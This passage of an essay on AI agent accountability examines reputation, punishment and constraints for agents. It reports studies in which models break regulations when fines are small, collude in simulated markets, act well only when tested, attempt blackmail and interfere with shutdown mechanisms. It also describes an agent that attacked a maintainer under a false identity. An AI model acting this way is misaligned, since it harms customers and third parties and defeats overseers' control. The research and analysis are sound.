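Customers may learn little about an agent's conduct from its rating. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that about 95% of listings on one large platform have near-top ratings, which makes it hard to tell good from bad. An agent can also build a good record quickly on tiny jobs and then cheat on a large one. It might complete a thousand $2 jobs honestly in an afternoon, and that record could make hiring it for a $5,000 job look safe unless the marketplace gives more weight to ratings for expensive work.

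### Eight conditions that agents are said to fail

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a working reputation and argue that language-model agents fail them.

| Condition | What reputation requires | The problem with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The old ratings describe whoever is being rated now | The same name can cover a different system |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Personas drift, and updates change behaviour |
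| Repeated dealings | The same party comes back | A different instance or version may do the next job |
| Memory | Both sides remember what happened, including penalties | Use doesn't alter the weights, and operators can edit stored memories |
| Observability | Others can find out what the party did | An agent may behave well only when it is being tested |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts the one who has it | Nothing in the agent is hurt |
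| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | New names and copies cost almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone penalised | Instances don't share their experience |

They trace all eight conditions to the human body, which lasts, suffers and can't be copied. They conclude that giving agents reputations is worse than useless, because customers will trust highly rated agents with more important work, and when something goes wrong, the score may draw attention away from the operator.

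Having a body explains how people meet these conditions, but reputation may not need everything that a body provides. Nowak and Sigmund's formula has no term for pain, because it comes from a model of evolution in which strategies that do badly leave fewer descendants, whether or not any individual regrets anything. Selection could work on agents in the same way. If customers abandon configurations that break promises, and operators copy the ones that keep them, promise-keeping will spread even if no agent minds losing a customer. This would still require honest records and names that are hard to replace, so it answers the objection about suffering but not the ones about identity.

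Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, resist a similar argument about companies run by AI systems, objecting that competition removes bad performers without teaching them anything. This is a good reason not to call the process accountability, although customers would still have better agents to choose from.

Companies are the obvious counterexample, since they have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply, much as Schlangen does about legal personality, that people ultimately bear the consequences. That is true, and it suggests attaching an agent's ratings to its operator. A shop that uses a chatbot meets most of the conditions that the chatbot fails, because the shop has a lasting name, remembers complaints, loses sales when reviews are bad, and can change the chatbot.

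Hu and colleagues accept that this works while an identifiable operator is in charge. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail when an agent has no operator. *No One to Blame* examines a case close to the last of these. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so people could blame only the agent by name. A bad reputation might have warned other projects about that name, but it couldn't have affected anyone who would care about it.

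### What each purpose of punishment would need

Lawyers and philosophers usually give four reasons for punishing people: to deter them, to give them what they deserve, to stop them from offending again, and to reform them. Hu and colleagues argue that all four fail for language-model agents, though their argument is stronger for some than for others.

Deterrence requires the prospect of a penalty to influence the agent's decisions. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator tells an agent that it has been punished for earlier misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when its context resets. The operator could, however, repeat the warning at the start of every conversation, and many agents now keep memories between sessions. As Hu and colleagues point out, an operator can edit or erase those memories. A record of past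 penalties can still influence an agent for as long as it stays in place, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

Retribution requires the wrongdoer to suffer for the wrong. If no loss is bad for an AI system, as Butlin and Viebahn argue about current ones, no punishment can give it what it deserves. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the resulting mismatch between people's desire to punish somebody and the lack of a suitable person to punish. The case against punishing AI is strongest when the purpose is retribution, and better memory in AI systems would not weaken it.

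Incapacitation means taking away the offender's power to repeat the offence. Hu and colleagues are right that deleting one instance achieves little, because the operator can start an identical one in seconds. But they are too pessimistic about incapacitation in general, because a marketplace can exclude every instance the operator runs, and a bank can cancel the credentials those instances share. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other restrictions, such as closing an agent's communication channels, limiting how far ahead it plans, and revoking its tools. For example, a chatbot without access to the payment system can't send money to the wrong person, however many copies are running.

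Rehabilitation is meant to change the offender's character. Hu and colleagues say that retraining a model doesn't count as rehabilitation, because engineers do it to the system, which undergoes no moral growth. This objection matters to anyone who wants the agent to understand what it did, but a customer who only wants the next promise kept may be satisfied with retraining if it works.

### What the public wants

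Many people want to punish AI systems. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 Americans online and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or fully autonomous, caused harm in medicine or war.

Participants rated how much the machines should be punished at an average of 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for humans. They thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans). Before reading the story, those assigned to a machine had rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96),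 without which a machine couldn't pay compensation.

Hu and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that the public sees punishing AI as futile. But participants leaned towards thinking that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55), which fits retraining rather well. Participants who expected punishment to deter wanted more of it, but those who believed more strongly that machines could learn did not, so the belief in learning doesn't explain the wish to punish.

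The study predates ChatGPT, and its stories of medical and military harm differ greatly from a late refund. Lima and colleagues also report that many participants wanted no punishment for the machines. Participants also held manufacturers, supervisors and others responsible, so the results don't suggest that punishing an agent would satisfy people who also want its operator held accountable.

### Penalties that the agent anticipates

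Recent experiments show that some models take threatened penalties into account, though not always as lawmakers would want. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant, told to watch costs. A state regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

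When the researchers told the models that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. Several other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, complied every time with or without the small fine. This drop in compliance resembles what happened at the Haifa day-care centres, where parents seemed to treat a small fine as a price.

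News of another company's punishment also affected compliance. With the regulation worded more neutrally and the small fine in place, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when the prompt added that another company had been fined. Hu and colleagues hold that agents can't learn from one another's punishment because they share no experience, but this result suggests that a sentence in the prompt can be enough for some models. Someone has to add that sentence, though, and a false report might work just as well. Each figure rests on at most 25 runs, so small differences mean little.

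The fine in this experiment fell on the company, and the agent lost nothing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, took the penalty from the model's own score. They gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science. A correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 1 and 100 points.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, a model gains on average from answering only if its probability of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). At a penalty of 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and at a penalty of 100 only if it is more than about 99% sure. But the models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

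The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The purchasing assistants compared prices and fines they were shown, whereas the other models had to judge and admit their own uncertainty, which their training had given them little reason to do. A chatbot faces both tasks. When it decides whether to honour a refund, it can weigh a known penalty as the purchasing assistants did. When it decides whether to write "by Friday" without being sure of the date, it has to judge and admit its own uncertainty, and a threatened penalty may have very little effect.

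### Penalties that somebody records and enforces

An agent may treat a penalty differently once it has seen somebody apply one. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement if each leaves some goods to the other.

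The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. With no rules against it, severe collusion appeared in half the runs. Adding a written prohibition to the models' prompts did not reliably reduce it. In the third regime, a public document listed the offences, the penalties and the ways a firm could restore its standing. Software looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The software never rewrote the firms' decisions, so the models were responding to the penalties and to what they were told about the rules.

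This is the best evidence so far that enforcement can influence agents that feel nothing, though it comes from a simulation. The third regime changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the penalties contributed. The software and the researchers also both judged collusion by market results, so the firms might have avoided whatever the software could detect without competing much harder.

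A record of penalties also has to influence the agent's later choices. Older and smaller models may be poor at using such a record. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play ten rounds of a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. People usually contribute less over the rounds as they see others holding back. The models could also see the earlier rounds, but their contributions stayed flat or rose. This working draft covers only one model family, with no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the agents now on sale.

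If AI agents deal mostly with one another, they will also have to do much of the punishing. In a similar game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Humans in an earlier study had punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and some never punished. The best groups cooperated as well as the humans had, but agents so reluctant to punish might do badly against a determined cheat.

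### Changing the successor

A developer can also penalize a bad answer during training. The penalty adjusts the model's weights, which produces a slightly different model that gives such answers less often, rather than making the original model fear the next penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with the same scoring rule that models had ignored in prompts. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the model got about 15% wrong without a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the error rate fell below 2%, and the model declined to answer 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether. On difficult mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems.

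A developer could train a refund chatbot in the same way, by penalising promises that the shop's systems don't carry out. The penalty would have to be moderate, or the chatbot would learn never to promise anything. This process doesn't require the chatbot to feel anything, so the argument that agents can't suffer doesn't show that penalties are useless.

This differs from holding the speaker to its word. The successor may make better promises to other people, but its training doesn't oblige it to keep the promise its predecessor made to the customer who missed out on her $400.

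### Moving only the operator

Many penalties for what a chatbot says never affect the chatbot. All the pressure on Aesthetify fell on people, and its chatbot's answers about the two doctors changed only because those people changed the system.

Hu and Rong think penalising a system's operator is a badly flawed arrangement. They define consequence reception as a lasting change that a sanction causes in whatever produces a system's future behaviour. When a court penalises an operator, they say, the sanction falls on somebody who didn't make the decision and may have been unable to prevent it. They give the example of Air Canada, which had no control over the model when it answered Jake Moffatt.

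The objection is sound when the operator could neither foresee nor limit what the agent did. It is weak for the airline, which chose to let a chatbot answer questions about fares and could have restricted it to approved text. An operator needs to be able to change the system before the next customer asks, as Aesthetify easily did, but it doesn't need to control each sentence as the model writes it.

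A penalty directed at the agent adds the most where the operator is missing or has little control, but it is also hardest to apply in those cases. A marketplace that can't find the operator can ban the agent's name, but someone may bring back the same configuration under a different name.

### Building agents that register consequences

Some researchers would like to build agents that consequences can reach directly. Hu and Rong say such an agent would need a "body", by which they mean four properties that software could have:

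1. a boundary, so that it is clear what a penalty applies to
2. a place where the effects of penalties accumulate
3. a process that turns those effects into lasting changes
4. future behaviour that depends on the changes

Present AI agents have been compared to people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. In a well-known gambling experiment, these patients could explain which choices were risky but kept making them. Similarly, a model can explain why it should keep its promises without this affecting what it does next.

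Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts and influence what the model does, including how often it attempts blackmail or exploits flaws in its tasks. As a starting point, Hu and Rong suggest connecting an outside penalty to patterns like these and letting the model keep learning after release so that the effect lasts. They call such a signal "pain" and take no position on whether the system would feel anything. Nobody has built this, and each part is an unsolved research problem.

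LaPosta (2026), in *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary*, proposes an approach closer to existing engineering. A system must pass three tests before its operator lets it take irreversible actions. It must keep a stable identity through restarts and updates, stick to its rules under temptation, and carry a record of penalties that the operator can't secretly erase. For the second test, LaPosta suggests 30 tempting requests, each worded five ways and repeated over three restarts, for a total of 450 trials. A system that fails any of the tests may still give advice, but a person must control any irreversible action.

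A shop could connect such a record to what its chatbot may do. An outside body would hold the record, and each late refund would lower the chatbot's limit by $50 until it had paid the next 100 refunds on time. The penalty would survive a restart, and it would protect customers whether or not it changed the model's behavior. LaPosta checks that the record lasts and that tampering can be detected, but not that the record makes the system behave better. A permanent record that nothing consults would pass that part of the test without having any effect. The test also assumes that the operator is careless rather than malicious, so it offers little protection against a shop that means to cheat.

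The more ambitious designs face a moral objection. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering, and an internal signal that works like pain poses that risk. If AI systems turned out to feel the signal, developers could have created millions of suffering beings to ensure that customers get refunds on time. Hu and Rong answer that without such systems, the penalties fall on people who couldn't control what happened. They add that they aren't arguing for building them and that keeping AI out of high-stakes work is an acceptable alternative. The objection seems decisive for refunds, because a shop can be made to pay $400 without anyone creating something that might suffer.

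The other danger is that an agent built to avoid penalties would have a reason to avoid correction. Like an agent guarding a large deposit, it could escape the penalty either by keeping its promise or by hiding that it had broken it. If the penalty is retraining or withdrawal, it would also have a reason to resist them. Hu and Rong cite a series of more than 100,000 trials in which several of 13 models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. One did so in up to 97% of trials, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those models had no artificial pain, so the trials don't test the proposal, but they give some reason to be careful about adding another motive to resist.

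### Constraints instead of trust

Hu and colleagues propose controlling agents in advance instead of trying to make them trustworthy. They would tie an agent's identity to its configuration and have software check its actions against a declared specification as it works, restricting or stopping the agent as soon as it departs from the specification. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a relevant older distinction in research on software agents between regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, and enforcement, which leaves it possible but penalises it. A payment system that rejects every refund above $200 uses regimentation.

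Regimentation has a clear advantage where the rule is simple. In the purchasing experiment, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the user pleaded an urgent deadline, the regulation was neutrally worded and the fine was small. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the user said restored full compliance in only one of the 12. An ordinary program that blocked orders to uncertified suppliers would have done so regardless of the deadline. Constraints can also contain an agent that hidden text has hijacked, whereas a good reputation only makes such an agent more dangerous.

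They work less well when nobody can write the rule in advance. A program can cap a refund, but it can't reliably recognise every misleading reassurance. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers, which brings back the problems of limited time and careless approval.

Even perfect constraints on what the agent can say wouldn't make its word binding. Suppose software lets the chatbot write "You will have your $400 refund by Friday" only after the payment system has scheduled the transfer. The customer can then rely on the sentence much as she would on a good timetable. But if the bank rejects the transfer, the software gives her no claim against anyone.

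The monitoring has a similar limit, because it compares what the agent does with the operator's specification, not with what the agent told the customer. If the shop's specification said to hold refunds for 30 days, the monitor would find nothing wrong on Saturday.
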